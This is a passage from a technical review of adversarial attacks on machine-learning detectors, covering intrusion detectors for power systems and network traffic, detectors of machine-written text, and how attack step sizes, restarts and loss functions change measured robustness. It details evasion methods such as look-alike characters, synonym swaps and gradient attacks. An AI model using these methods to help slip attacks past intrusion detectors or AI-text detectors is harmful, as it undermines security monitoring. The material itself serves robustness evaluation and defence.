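| | θ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 | 95% | 68% |
| Preprint, J48 | θ = 0.1, γ = 0.3 | 45% | 59% |
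| | θ = 0.3, γ = 0.2 | 82% | 59% |
| Journal, random forest | no attack | 54% | 38% |
| | θ = 0.2, γ = 0.4 | 34% | 38% |
| | θ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 | 61% | 38% |
| Journal, J48 | no attack | 56% | 42% |
| | θ = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | 27% | 42% |
| | θ = 0.6, γ = 0.1 | 68% | 42% |

Against the random forest, the attack with θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4 can change up to 51 of the 128 features in steps of 0.2. With θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it can change up to 115 features in steps of 0.5, but far fewer malicious points get through. In the journal version, both detectors caught more malicious points under some settings than they did without an attack.

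Anthi and colleagues concluded that an attacker has to tune these settings carefully. The matrices support that, because results can differ more between two settings than between an attack and no attack.

They also tested a defence by adding some of the altered points to the training data (20% of one attacked set in the preprint and 10% in the journal version), retraining the detectors and testing them on other combinations of θ and γ. The random forest improved on every combination, and J48 improved significantly on about 30% of them. These results probably overstate the benefit, because every combination started from the same malicious points, so some of the test points had near copies in the training data.

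### Problems with the numbers

Several errors make the exact figures unreliable. The most confusing is that the preprint swaps the two settings when it describes the attack, calling θ the percentage of features and γ the amount of noise. Under that reading, the random forest's worst result would involve 25 features and steps of 0.4, instead of 51 features and steps of 0.2. The journal version keeps the swapped description but uses the correct meanings in an example. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) repeats the swap in a study of a water-treatment plant.

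The false-positive rates are far too high for practical use. In the preprint, the random forest flagged 68% of benign points at every setting, because the attack did not alter them. At θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4, the forest flagged attacked malicious points less often than benign ones. The journal version's rates of 38% and 42% are lower but still impractical.

The preprint has no usable baseline either. One matrix that it presents as a result on the original test set almost certainly describes the training split. The matrix contains 47,026 points and the attacked sets contain 31,351, which are 60% and 40% of the data, the sizes of the training and test splits. For each label, the two counts also add up to the total in the data. For example, the "clean" matrix has 13,725 benign points and the attacked sets have 8,989, which together make all 22,714. The matrix gives a weighted F1 of about 0.88,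 close to the 0.87 that J48 scored in cross-validation on the training data and far from the 0.66 reported for the test set.

The same preprint reports an F1 of 0.57 for the random forest at θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4, but the confusion matrix gives about 0.51. The journal version fixes the baseline by reporting clean and attacked results for the same 12,585 points, but it swaps the two detectors' benign rows in the attacked matrices. Swapping them back reproduces the printed F1 scores of 0.55 for the random forest and 0.63 for J48, so the table above uses the corrected rows. The text also gives 3,560 malicious test points, while the matrices have 3,596.

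A bigger puzzle in both versions is the gap between the random forest's cross-validation and test scores. It scored 0.93 or 0.94 in cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back parts of the training data. On the test set, before any attack, it scored 0.67 in the preprint and 0.61 in the journal version. A random split into training and test data should give similar scores for both. The gap suggests that the test data was processed differently, perhaps with a different scaling, although the published figures can't confirm this.

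Anthi and colleagues' example of an altered point raises a similar doubt. In the preprint, the four features shown for θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 differ from the originals only by rounding to three significant figures. At θ = 0.9, one of these features rises from 0.361 to 0.538. A step of 0.9 should have taken it to the maximum of 1, so the attack may have run on features on a different scale from the one printed. Rounding alone can also move a value across a split point in a tree. A control run with θ = 0 would have shown how much of the effect came from processing.

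On both versions of the test set, the random forest catches many more attacked points at θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 than at θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4. The sizes of the differences are much less reliable than this pattern.

Alshehhi (2025) found something similar in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, a later student project that Anthi supervised at Cardiff University, where most of the team worked. Alshehhi tested a random forest with both JSMA and FGSM. Accuracy fell most notably at low settings, to 0.76 for JSMA at θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.4, and to 0.64 for FGSM with ε of only 0.01. Under intense JSMA changes, one defended version of the forest did better than the baseline, with an F1 score of 0.90.

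Power-system data don't always produce this pattern. Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek, in *Penetrating the Power Grid*, used data from the same testbed and also ran a transfer attack, with substitutes trained on a separate part of the data. As they raised FGSM's ε from 0 to 0.45, their random forest's accuracy fell steadily from 84.7% to 68.0%, and the accuracy of XGBoost, another tree ensemble, fell from 94.6% to 72.0%. JSMA cut the random forest's accuracy to 64.2%, but they give no θ or γ, so this result can't be compared with any combination of settings in the Cardiff sweep.

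### Why a perfect attack can't get weaker

Every change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. A change to 12 features is allowed when the limit is 51, and a change of 0.1 is allowed when the limit is 0.2. Let B be the set of permitted changes and m(B) the lowest score that any of them can give a particular input. Then

if B ⊆ B′, then m(B′) ≤ m(B)

because the search over B′ could always return the best change in B. With the same inputs, detector and threshold, the detection rate under a perfect attack therefore stays level or falls as the budget grows. It also can't exceed the clean rate, because every budget allows the attacker to change nothing. If a measured detection rate rises with the budget, the search has missed changes that it was free to make.

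This argument applies to budgets, so it needs care with JSMA. If the attack can change a feature repeatedly, raising θ doesn't enlarge the set of permitted changes. It only alters which points the attack visits, so a larger step can give a worse result without contradicting the argument. For example, a feature that starts at 0.10 reaches 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00 in steps of 0.2, but 0.40, 0.70 and 1.00 in steps of 0.3.

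The two results for the random forest break the rule. Raising θ from 0.2 to 0.5 and γ from 0.4 to 0.9 enlarges the budget whether θ is a step or a cap, so detection should not have risen from 56% to 95%. The preprint's two J48 results are weaker evidence because the setting with the higher detection rate had a larger θ but a smaller γ, so neither budget contains the other. The attack clearly failed in the journal version's J48 result at θ = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, where detection was higher than with no attack.

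### What makes the search fail

The best-supported explanation for the Cardiff results is poor transfer. JSMA can't raise the detection rate when it runs directly on the target, because it only alters malicious inputs that the target already flags. In the journal version, however, the random forest flagged 1,930 malicious points without an attack and 2,206 at θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, so after the attack it caught at least 276 points that it had missed before. For J48 at θ = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, the number was at least 442. Unless the data processing caused this, the substitute was steering the attack toward changes that made the tree models more likely to flag the points.

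The results at a fixed θ also point to transfer. In the preprint, Anthi and colleagues name θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4 as the best choice against the random forest, which implies that raising γ above 0.4 at the same θ did no more damage and probably did less. On the substitute, a larger γ can only add successes. If some evasions were lost on the forest, it was because the attack kept altering points that the forest already missed but the substitute still flagged. The steady decline Mutua and colleagues measured shows that transfer to trees doesn't always fail this way.

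Overshoot may also contribute, but it doesn't explain why the results vary so irregularly with step size. Suppose a decision tree lets a flow through only if the gap between packets is between 0.4 and 0.6. Starting from 0.1, two steps of 0.2 reach 0.5, but a single step of 0.9 reaches 1.0, and an attack that only raises features can't lower the value again. The most damaging settings in the preprint used steps of 0.1 and 0.2, which fits this explanation. But the journal version lists θ = 0.8 and γ = 0.7 as doing the same damage to the random forest as θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4. It also lists θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2 among the settings that improved J48's score.

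Early stopping could make a larger θ weaker in a transfer attack. JSMA stops once it has fooled the substitute. Small steps may spread the change over many features, while large steps may need only one pair. The altered point then differs from the original in just two features, which the target may hardly use. Galloway and colleagues' table shows a gap between permitted and realised shares, so JSMA often stops well short of its limit. None of these studies tested how stopping affects transfer. A direct test would let the attack continue after it fools the substitute and check whether more points fool the target.

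Large changes may also produce points unlike anything in the training data. Clipping keeps each feature within its range, but it doesn't prevent impossible combinations, such as voltages and currents that no real power system would produce together. Anthi and colleagues suggest that some altered points became easier to tell apart from benign ones. In the preprint's training split, 71% of the points were malicious, so a forest might well have predicted that label more often for unfamiliar points. Alshehhi's defended forest did better than the baseline under intense changes, which is also consistent with this explanation. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody measured how far the altered points were from the training data.

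For single-step attacks such as FGSM, there is direct evidence of a different cause, which is that the single gradient becomes a poor guide when ε is large. Galloway and colleagues started from images of random noise and used one gradient step to push a small CIFAR-10 network towards a chosen label. They tried values of ε from 0 to 255 on the pixel scale. Success peaked at an ε of around 20 and then fell almost exponentially. The attacker had full access to the model, so transfer was not involved. On the larger network from Mądry and colleagues, success levelled off after an early rise, and Galloway and colleagues cite earlier work in which taking several steps made that network give wrong labels with maximum confidence.

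This could explain why FGSM did so much damage at ε = 0.01 in Alshehhi's project, although poor transfer could explain it too. The problem applies less directly to JSMA, which recomputes the derivatives after every step. But a step of 0.9 covers most of a feature's range, so JSMA with a large θ has much the same problem within each step.

### Keeping the best result from smaller budgets

Because the budgets are nested, an evaluator also has a simple way to keep the measured detection rate from rising as the budget grows. The evaluator runs the attack at each budget, records which inputs got past the target, and counts an input as evaded at a given budget if any run within that budget succeeded. Nicolae and colleagues describe a similar option for FGSM in their library. It tries ε in increasing steps and stops at the first success, so raising the limit can't lose an evasion found at a smaller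 one.

An evaluation should combine the results input by input. In the preprint, 9,732 malicious points evaded the random forest at θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4, and 1,024 did at θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. An attacker allowed the larger budget could use either result for each point, so the total number of evasions is between 9,732, if the larger group contains all of the smaller one, and 10,756, if the groups don't overlap. The detection rate at the larger budget is therefore between 52% and 56%, instead of 95%. Using only the most damaging combination for the whole dataset would give 56% and could miss some evasions.

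The repair requires querying the detector to check which version of each input evades it. An evaluator can do that, but an insider may not be able to. For an insider without that access, a larger change may really work less often, and the unrepaired curve shows how one fixed choice of settings would perform. The repaired curve describes a stronger attacker, who can try several versions and keep whichever works.

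## How does detection fall as the budget grows?

Detectors with similar detection rates at a small budget can have very different rates at a larger one. Zaro ran the same attack on a small neural network and a random forest. When each feature could move by 0.1, both detected more than 99% of the malicious flows. When each could move by 0.5, the forest detected 99.8%, but the network detected only 18.7%.

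### What the shape of a curve shows

A robustness curve gives the share of inputs whose smallest successful change, δ*(x), is larger than the budget. Between a smaller budget ε₁ and a larger one ε₂, it therefore falls by

ρ(ε₁) − ρ(ε₂) = the share of inputs for which ε₁ < ‖δ*(x)‖ ≤ ε₂

The size of δ*(x) is the input's distance from the decision boundary, which separates the inputs the detector flags from those it lets through. The curve is steep at distances where many inputs lie and flat where few do.

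Three hypothetical detectors catch every malicious input when there is no attack. For the first, the inputs' distances from the decision boundary are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, so detection falls gradually, to 60% at ε = 0.2 and 40% at ε = 0.3. For the second, the distances are spread evenly from 0.24 to 0.26, so detection drops from 100% at ε = 0.2 to zero at ε = 0.3. The average distance is 0.25 for both. This average always equals the area under the full curve of detection rate against ε, so neither measure shows whether detection falls gradually or suddenly. The third detector still catches everything at ε = 0.5. Either all its inputs are further than that from the boundary, or no change of any size works because the attacker can't alter the features that matter.

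If the score is a weighted sum and every feature can move by up to ε, an input's distance from the decision boundary is its margin f(x) divided by the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is the same for every input, so the curve of detection rate against ε shows how the margins are distributed. If a detector gives most malicious inputs nearly the same score, its detection rate will fall sharply over a narrow range of ε.

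A measured detection curve can be flat because the attack was weak, and it doesn't show how detection changes between tested budgets. If detection falls from 91% at ε = 0.2 to 19% at ε = 0.5, the drop could be sudden or gradual.

### Curves for eleven tabular datasets

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, measured such curves on 11 datasets, on subjects from wine quality to particle physics. They scaled every numerical feature to 0–1 and tested ε at 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The four models were logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers, a type of network best known from language models. The reported success rate includes records the model already misclassified, so each curve starts at the model's ordinary error rate, between 3% and 36%.

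The results include all the main curve shapes. On the jm1 dataset, attack success jumped from its starting level to almost 100% for several attacks and models. Logistic regression often showed similar jumps on the numerical datasets, as one would expect if many records have similar margins. On census data, the two transformers' performance declined at larger budgets than the other models' did. On two other datasets, FGSM did about as well as PGD, so a single gradient step was enough there.

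He et al. also noted the budget at which each curve levelled off, most commonly ε = 0.3 for FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM, which is PGD without the random start). That is a large change, equal to 30% of a feature's range. On one dataset, every record that these attacks altered at that budget was a statistical outlier compared with the original data. Only 6% to 9% of the records altered by the Carlini and Wagner attack, a minimum-norm attack, were outliers, but it also succeeded less often.

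On five datasets, BIM's success rate against one of the transformers rose and then fell as the budget grew. On MiniBooNE, which has 50 features, it fell from 100% to about 40%. A perfect attack can't get weaker as its budget grows, so BIM must have missed changes that would have worked. BIM had full access to the model, so the drop can't be due to poor transfer, which may explain the one in the Cardiff sweep.

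When He and colleagues reduced the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, the drop disappeared. However, they report the original attack's step size inconsistently, as ε/10 in the set-up and as a fixed 0.2 in their explanation of the drop.

### Four intrusion detectors at four budgets

Zaro's flows come from CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset of labelled traffic captured over five days. Zaro used a version in which other researchers had corrected errors in how the flows were built and labelled. Removing duplicates left about 1.7 million flows. The attacks belong to six families: denial of service (DoS), distributed denial of service (DDoS), port scans, password guessing, botnets and web attacks.

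The detectors were a random forest, XGBoost, a small convolutional network (1D-CNN) and a transformer (FT-Transformer). Zaro trained each one five times with different random seeds, which changed the data split, the sample and the starting weights. Before the attack, every detector caught at least 99.9% of malicious flows with thresholds set for 1% false positives.

The attacks could change 42 of the 82 features. ε is measured in standard deviations of a feature after a logarithmic transformation. For a feature with raw value x and standard deviation σ after the transformation, a step of ε multiplies 1 + |x| by exp(εσ). For a typical feature, this factor is 1.18 at ε = 0.05, 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5. An attacker who normally sends 99 packets could therefore send 52 to 189 at ε = 0.2, or 19 to 499 at ε = 0.5. Zaro describes the first range as plausible and treats the second as a stress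 test.

The factor varies a lot between features. At ε = 0.5, it is between 2.4 and 13 for the middle half of them.

The table shows detection rates under Zaro's first query-based search, a version of a method called SimBA.

| Detector | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.7% | 99.3% | 90.9% | 18.7% |
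| FT-Transformer | 99.7% | 99.4% | 94.6% | 66.7% |

Detection by the two tree ensembles stays flat as the budget grows. The 1D-CNN loses less than one percentage point up to ε = 0.1, about eight more by 0.2 and another 72 by 0.5. Most of its flows therefore seem to be between 0.2 and 0.5 from the decision boundary, although SimBA can only put an upper limit on the distance. Detection fell sharply with every seed, to between 7.1% and 31.5% at ε = 0.5.

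These rates probably overstate detection of later traffic, because the random split put flows from the same attack session in both the training and the test data. Zaro repeated the test for three detectors, training on the earliest 70% of each family and testing on the rest. Under this split, the 1D-CNN's lowest detection rate at budgets up to 0.2 fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, while both tree ensembles stayed above 98%.

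### The same budget with different attacks

At ε = 0.5, the result for the 1D-CNN depends almost entirely on how well the attacker chooses the direction of each change.

| Attack at ε = 0.5 | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| FGSM, transferred | 100.0% | 99.9% | 78.9% | 97.3% |
| PGD, transferred | 100.0% | 99.9% | 75.8% | 97.4% |
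| PGD, white-box | – | – | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| SimBA | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

Randomly moving each changeable feature up or down by the full ε lowered the 1D-CNN's detection by only about three points. Changes computed on a substitute network and transferred to the detector lowered it by about 24 points, and changes computed on the detector itself lowered it by 78. Testing only the transferred attacks would therefore have greatly underestimated the detector's vulnerability.

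Part of SimBA's apparent advantage over white-box PGD may come from the mix of flows, because Zaro ran the two attacks on different samples. PGD attacked 14,642 flows per seed, of which 10,000 were DoS or DDoS. SimBA attacked 2,253, which matches 500 flows from each of the four large families plus all 253 botnet and web-attack flows. The neural networks were least robust on those two small families, which make up 11% of SimBA's sample but less than 2% of PGD's.

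Other neural detectors fail at a much smaller ε. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024) attacked a network with five hidden layers. A single FGSM step with ε = 0.03 cut its accuracy from 86% to 2%. They attacked the whole test set, so the detector misclassified almost all benign and malicious traffic. Their ε isn't directly comparable with Zaro's because the two studies processed features differently. They also describe no limit on which features the attack could change. Still, the result shows that neural intrusion detectors aren't always safe at small budgets.

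### Are the flat curves real?

Zaro checked the tree ensembles with a mixed-integer program, which either finds a successful change within the budget or proves that none exists. The program covered up to 200 flows per family for each seed.

At ε = 0.2, the true detection rate on these flows was between 99.8% and 99.9% for the random forest, and 100.0% for XGBoost after rounding. At ε = 0.5, it was between 98.8% and 99.3% for the forest and between 99.3% and 99.7% for XGBoost. These are ranges because the solver left 49 cases undecided, mostly because it ran out of time or its solution didn't evade the real model. It found 55 genuine evasions in all.

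So the trees are robust within this budget, and the quicker searches had missed very little. The exact search doesn't show why, but Zaro suspects that many of the trees' splits use features the attacker couldn't change, such as the victim's responses. Zaro didn't test this. If it's true, the flat curves depend on which 42 features the attacker could change, and an attacker who could influence some of the other 40 might get a very different result.

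### Flows that couldn't exist

Changing features separately can make a flow's values inconsistent. For example, bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Zaro checked eight such identities, and all eight held for every unaltered test flow. After an attack, each identity failed in 74% to 93% of flows on average, depending on the attack and budget, and this range includes attacks with a budget of only ε = 0.05.

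Zaro repeated the main attacks, recalculating the derived features after every step, because omitting this recalculation could have invalidated the curves. Under SimBA at ε = 0.5, recalculation changed detection from 18.7% to 20.7% for the 1D-CNN and from 66.7% to 65.6% for the FT-Transformer. Detection for the tree ensembles changed by 0.1 points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

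At budgets up to 0.2, the lowest detection rate over the repeated attacks rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the 1D-CNN and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for the FT-Transformer. The contradictions therefore don't explain the shapes of the curves. The repaired flows are consistent on these eight points, but a real sequence of packets still might not be able to produce them.

### Robustness and unfamiliar attacks

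Zaro's original plan was to use altered flows as a substitute for new kinds of attack, which are hard to collect in advance. To check whether this was reasonable, Zaro removed one attack family at a time from the training data, retrained the detectors and measured how often they detected attacks from the removed family.

| Detection rate at 1% false positives | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
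|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, lowest rate at ε ≤ 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Unseen families, average of six | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| Unseen DDoS | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Unseen DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Unseen port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |

The FT-Transformer withstood the alterations fairly well but missed most of the unfamiliar attacks. Both tree ensembles scored 99.7% on altered flows, yet XGBoost caught only about half as many flows from unseen families as the random forest did. The trees did better than the neural networks on both measures, but four models provide only weak evidence that one measure predicts the other.

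The curve covers only attacks near those the detector already knows, and a new family may be in a different region. This would explain why every model caught unseen DDoS, which probably resembles the DoS traffic still in the training data. Results for the other families could depend heavily on the seed. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four.

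The gap also appears on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a second corrected dataset. There, the lowest detection rate on altered flows exceeded the average rate on unseen families by 16.5 points for the random forest, 28.1 for XGBoost and 67.9 for the 1D-CNN. Zaro recommends reporting the two measures separately.

### Detectors of machine-written text

For detectors of machine-written text, the budget is usually the share of characters or words that an attack may change. Text has no natural equivalent of ε, because a character is either replaced or left alone.

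Many studies test each alteration at only one rate. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a benchmark of over six million machine-written texts with 11 kinds of alteration. They assumed the writer knows nothing about the detector, and they chose one rate for each alteration after checking by hand that the changes weren't conspicuous. The rate was 5% for swapping upper and lower case, 20% for misspellings, 50% for synonyms and 100% for look-alike characters from other alphabets.

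These rates are shares of the places where a change is possible, so they can be much larger than the share of the text that changes. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) found that the synonym attack, at a rate of 50%, replaced a median of 21% of the words.

The table gives detection rates from Dugan and colleagues at a false-positive rate of 5%. Binoculars compares how well two language models predict a text, RADAR is a classifier trained to resist paraphrasing, and the other two detectors are commercial products.

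| Detector | Unaltered | Synonyms | Look-alike characters | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 43.5% | 37.7% | 80.3% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.5% | 59.3% | 67.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 64.0% |
| Originality | 85.0% | 96.5% | 9.3% | 96.7% |

Each alteration has only one rate, so each curve has two points and its shape is unknown. Synonyms and paraphrasing raise Originality's detection rate. This doesn't contradict the rule that a perfect attack can't get weaker as its budget grows, because these alterations don't search for changes that fool the detector. They measure the average effect of a kind of editing and provide little information about the distance to the decision boundary.

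In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) measured a full curve of detection against budget. They replaced random characters with look-alikes and tested a detector built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

| Share of characters replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 100% | 87% | 68% | 60% | 59% | 59% |

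Detection falls early and then levels off. The detector splits text into chunks of several characters, and a single look-alike character can turn a common chunk into a rare one. If replacements are random, a 20% rate already alters about two-thirds of five-letter words, so further replacements affect fewer new words. Detection may also level off because the replacements fool the detector completely on some texts and hardly affect it on others. At the 30% rate, the average score was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the share of texts detected, so most scores must have been close to 0 or 1.

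The height of this curve means little, because at the same threshold the detector flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts, more than the 59% of altered machine text it caught. A much stricter threshold removed the false positives but cut detection of unaltered machine text to 1.2%. Creanga and Dinu also report that the detector's scores separated human from machine abstracts perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with their failure to find a threshold that worked.

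Replacing words can have much less effect. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) describes a text classifier whose accuracy on text from GPT-2, an early language model, fell by less than about 0.06 even when random synonyms replaced every eligible noun, verb, adjective and adverb. However, accuracy isn't directly comparable with detection at a fixed false-positive rate.

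Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors, setting each threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. The synonym attack cut the detection rate from 74% to 30% for Binoculars and from 69% to 22% for Fast-DetectGPT. Both detectors rely on how predictable each word is. Machine-written text contains many highly predictable words, and most synonyms are less predictable. The attack had much less effect on the two trained classifiers, but RADAR's detection rate still fell from 24% to 16%.

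The researchers also altered human-written text in the same way, which most studies don't do. Adding invisible characters raised one detector's detection rate on machine text from 21% to 95%, but it also raised the false positive rate on human text from 1% to 98%. The detector was responding to the characters and no longer distinguished machine text from human text. A rising detection curve for altered machine text can therefore hide this failure unless the evaluator also measures false positives on altered human text.

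Both of Shill and Nandi's collections date from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to newer language models. The source of the text affected eight of the nine detectors more than any alteration did.

### Comparing the curves

Budgets in different domains have different units, so 5% of characters can't be compared directly with an ε of 0.2. The effects of random changes are easier to compare. Random noise hardly affected Zaro's detectors, even at ε = 0.5, but in Creanga and Dinu's test, random look-alike characters got 41% of texts past the detector. A small random change to a number usually leaves a similar number, whereas a look-alike gives the detector a different symbol, even though a reader sees no difference.

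This also makes the change easy to undo. When Creanga and Dinu converted look-alike characters back to ordinary letters before running the detector, the evasion rate fell from 41% to 2%. Shill and Nandi restored detection by removing invisible characters, but they couldn't undo synonym swaps, because nothing in the text shows which word was replaced.

Altered numbers cannot be repaired so simply. Merzouk and colleagues tried to reconstruct the original flows with a diffusion model, a network that adds noise to data and then removes it. This raised accuracy under attack from 2% to 78%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered data from 86% to 80%.

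The curves can also end at different levels. If a budget allows any possible input, as ε = 1 does in He and colleagues' benchmark, a perfect attack always brings robust accuracy to zero. A curve can stay above zero at any budget if the attacker can't change some features or has to preserve the text's meaning. Zaro's exact search shows that the random forest's high detection rate at ε = 0.5 isn't due to a weak attack, at least for the flows and features tested. The RoBERTa detector's plateau at 59% could be, because the replacements were random and a search might have found more effective ones.

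## How much does the tuning of the search change the result?

A classifier that looks robust can fail on almost every input when the attack uses better search settings, even with the same perturbation budget. In a 2018 test on a defended image classifier, changing the step size, number of steps and number of restarts lowered robust accuracy from 70.6% to 5.0%.

### How each setting can fail

Too few steps, or steps that are too small, can leave part of the perturbation budget unused. With ε = 0.1, ten steps of 0.005 from the original input can change each feature by at most 0.05, so an input whose smallest successful change is 0.08 would count as robust. A random start doesn't fully solve this, because a feature that starts at +0.1 has to move by 0.2 to reach −0.1. The number of steps times the step size should therefore be at least ε when starting from the original input and 2ε when starting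 from a random point.

That is only a minimum, because it assumes that every step goes in the same direction. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the original test of a defence that combines several networks. The test used ten steps of 0.003 with ε = 0.031, so the attack could reach 0.030, almost the whole budget. Robust accuracy was 48% with those ten steps and zero with 100.

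A step can also be too large. If it is 2ε, PGD always moves each feature to an end of its allowed range and never tests the values in between. Steps that were too large probably explain why BIM got weaker at large budgets on some of He and colleagues' tabular datasets.

Restarts matter when the loss has many separate peaks around an input, because an attack that follows the gradient usually climbs whichever peak is nearest. If a single random start succeeds with probability p, then r independent starts succeed with probability

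1 − (1 − p)ʳ

When p is 1 in 1,000, one start almost always fails, 1,000 starts succeed 63% of the time, and 10,000 starts almost always succeed.

The loss function can leave the attack with no gradient to follow. Suppose a detector converts a raw score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that a flow is malicious, and the attack tries to raise the loss −log p. The gradient of this loss is −(1 − p) times the gradient of s. At s = 20, p is about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. The computed gradient is then zero, and the attack makes no progress. Dividing every score by 10 gives s = 2 and p = 0.88, which makes the gradient usable again. Dividing the threshold by 10 as well keeps every flow's label the same.

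Query-based attacks can run out of queries before they finish searching. Zaro's first search tries up to two values for each of 42 features, so one pass can take 84 queries. With a limit of 40, it might test only 20 of the features. Other attacks estimate the gradient from random probes around the input. With 1,000 queries, such an attack can take ten steps with 100 probes each or 100 steps with ten probes each, but the direction of each step is much less accurate with only ten probes.

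### The logit-pairing defences

The 2018 test covered a group of defences that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had proposed a few months earlier in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Logits are the raw scores that a network gives each label before converting them into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing trains the network to give similar logits to an image and its attacked version. Clean logit pairing does the same for pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing keeps the logits small. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

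In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained their own versions of these defences and searched a grid of step sizes and step counts. They then added restarts and counted an image as robust only if every restart failed. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits at ε = 0.3.

| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts |
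|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The default settings, shown in the first column, allow a total movement of 0.4, so the attack could reach the edge of the budget from the original image. It failed because clean logit pairing and logit squeezing had filled the loss surface with local peaks. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts found a high enough loss. Switching to SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, still left logit squeezing at 54.1% with one start.

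Tuning the search hardly affected the methods that train on attacked images. Adversarial training, which Mosbach and colleagues also tested, lost about 7 points between the first column and the last, while logit squeezing lost 66. Adversarial logit pairing beat adversarial training by only nine images out of 1,000.

On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller set of photographs, tuning the attack reversed the ranking of two networks. Under the default attack, a network released by Kannan and colleagues scored 31.8% and an adversarially trained network scored 25.5%. Under the strongest attack, the Kannan network fell to 3.6% and the adversarially trained one to 16.3%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* also found that the ranking of defences against a single attack can change with the number of iterations.

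### An attack that sets its own step size

A grid search for every new defence takes a lot of work, and an evaluator has little incentive to do it well on their own defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced a version of PGD called Auto-PGD, or APGD, in which the user chooses only the number of steps. With 100 steps, it works like this:

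1. Start with a step size of 2ε, and always remember the point with the highest loss so far.
2. Review progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss hasn't improved since the last review and that review left the step size unchanged.
4. After halving, return to the best point found and continue from there.

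The large early steps explore the whole budget, and the smaller later ones improve on the best point.

Croce and Hein also replaced cross-entropy, the usual loss, whose gradient can vanish in the way described above. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the logit of the correct label, the maximum is over all the other labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves the ratio unchanged, so large logits can't hide the gradient. The formula needs at least three labels, so it doesn't work on a detector that only separates malicious from benign. An evaluator can make such a detector's raw score the target of the attack instead.

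The loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 models, the best of the fixed-step versions of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. APGD, which sets the step size automatically, left 54.0% and 48.5%. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by about 4 to 6 points, and switching to the automatic step size lowered it by about 1 to 2.

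AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD, one for each loss, with FAB and Square Attack. FAB is a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack uses no gradients and up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 models from recent papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The median drop was about 4 points, but 13 models dropped by more than 10 and eight by more than 30. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

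The table shows results for four CIFAR-10 models with ε of about 0.031: the adversarially trained network from Mądry et al. and the defences by Wang and Zhang, Atzmon et al., and Xiao et al.

| Defence | No attack | Original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
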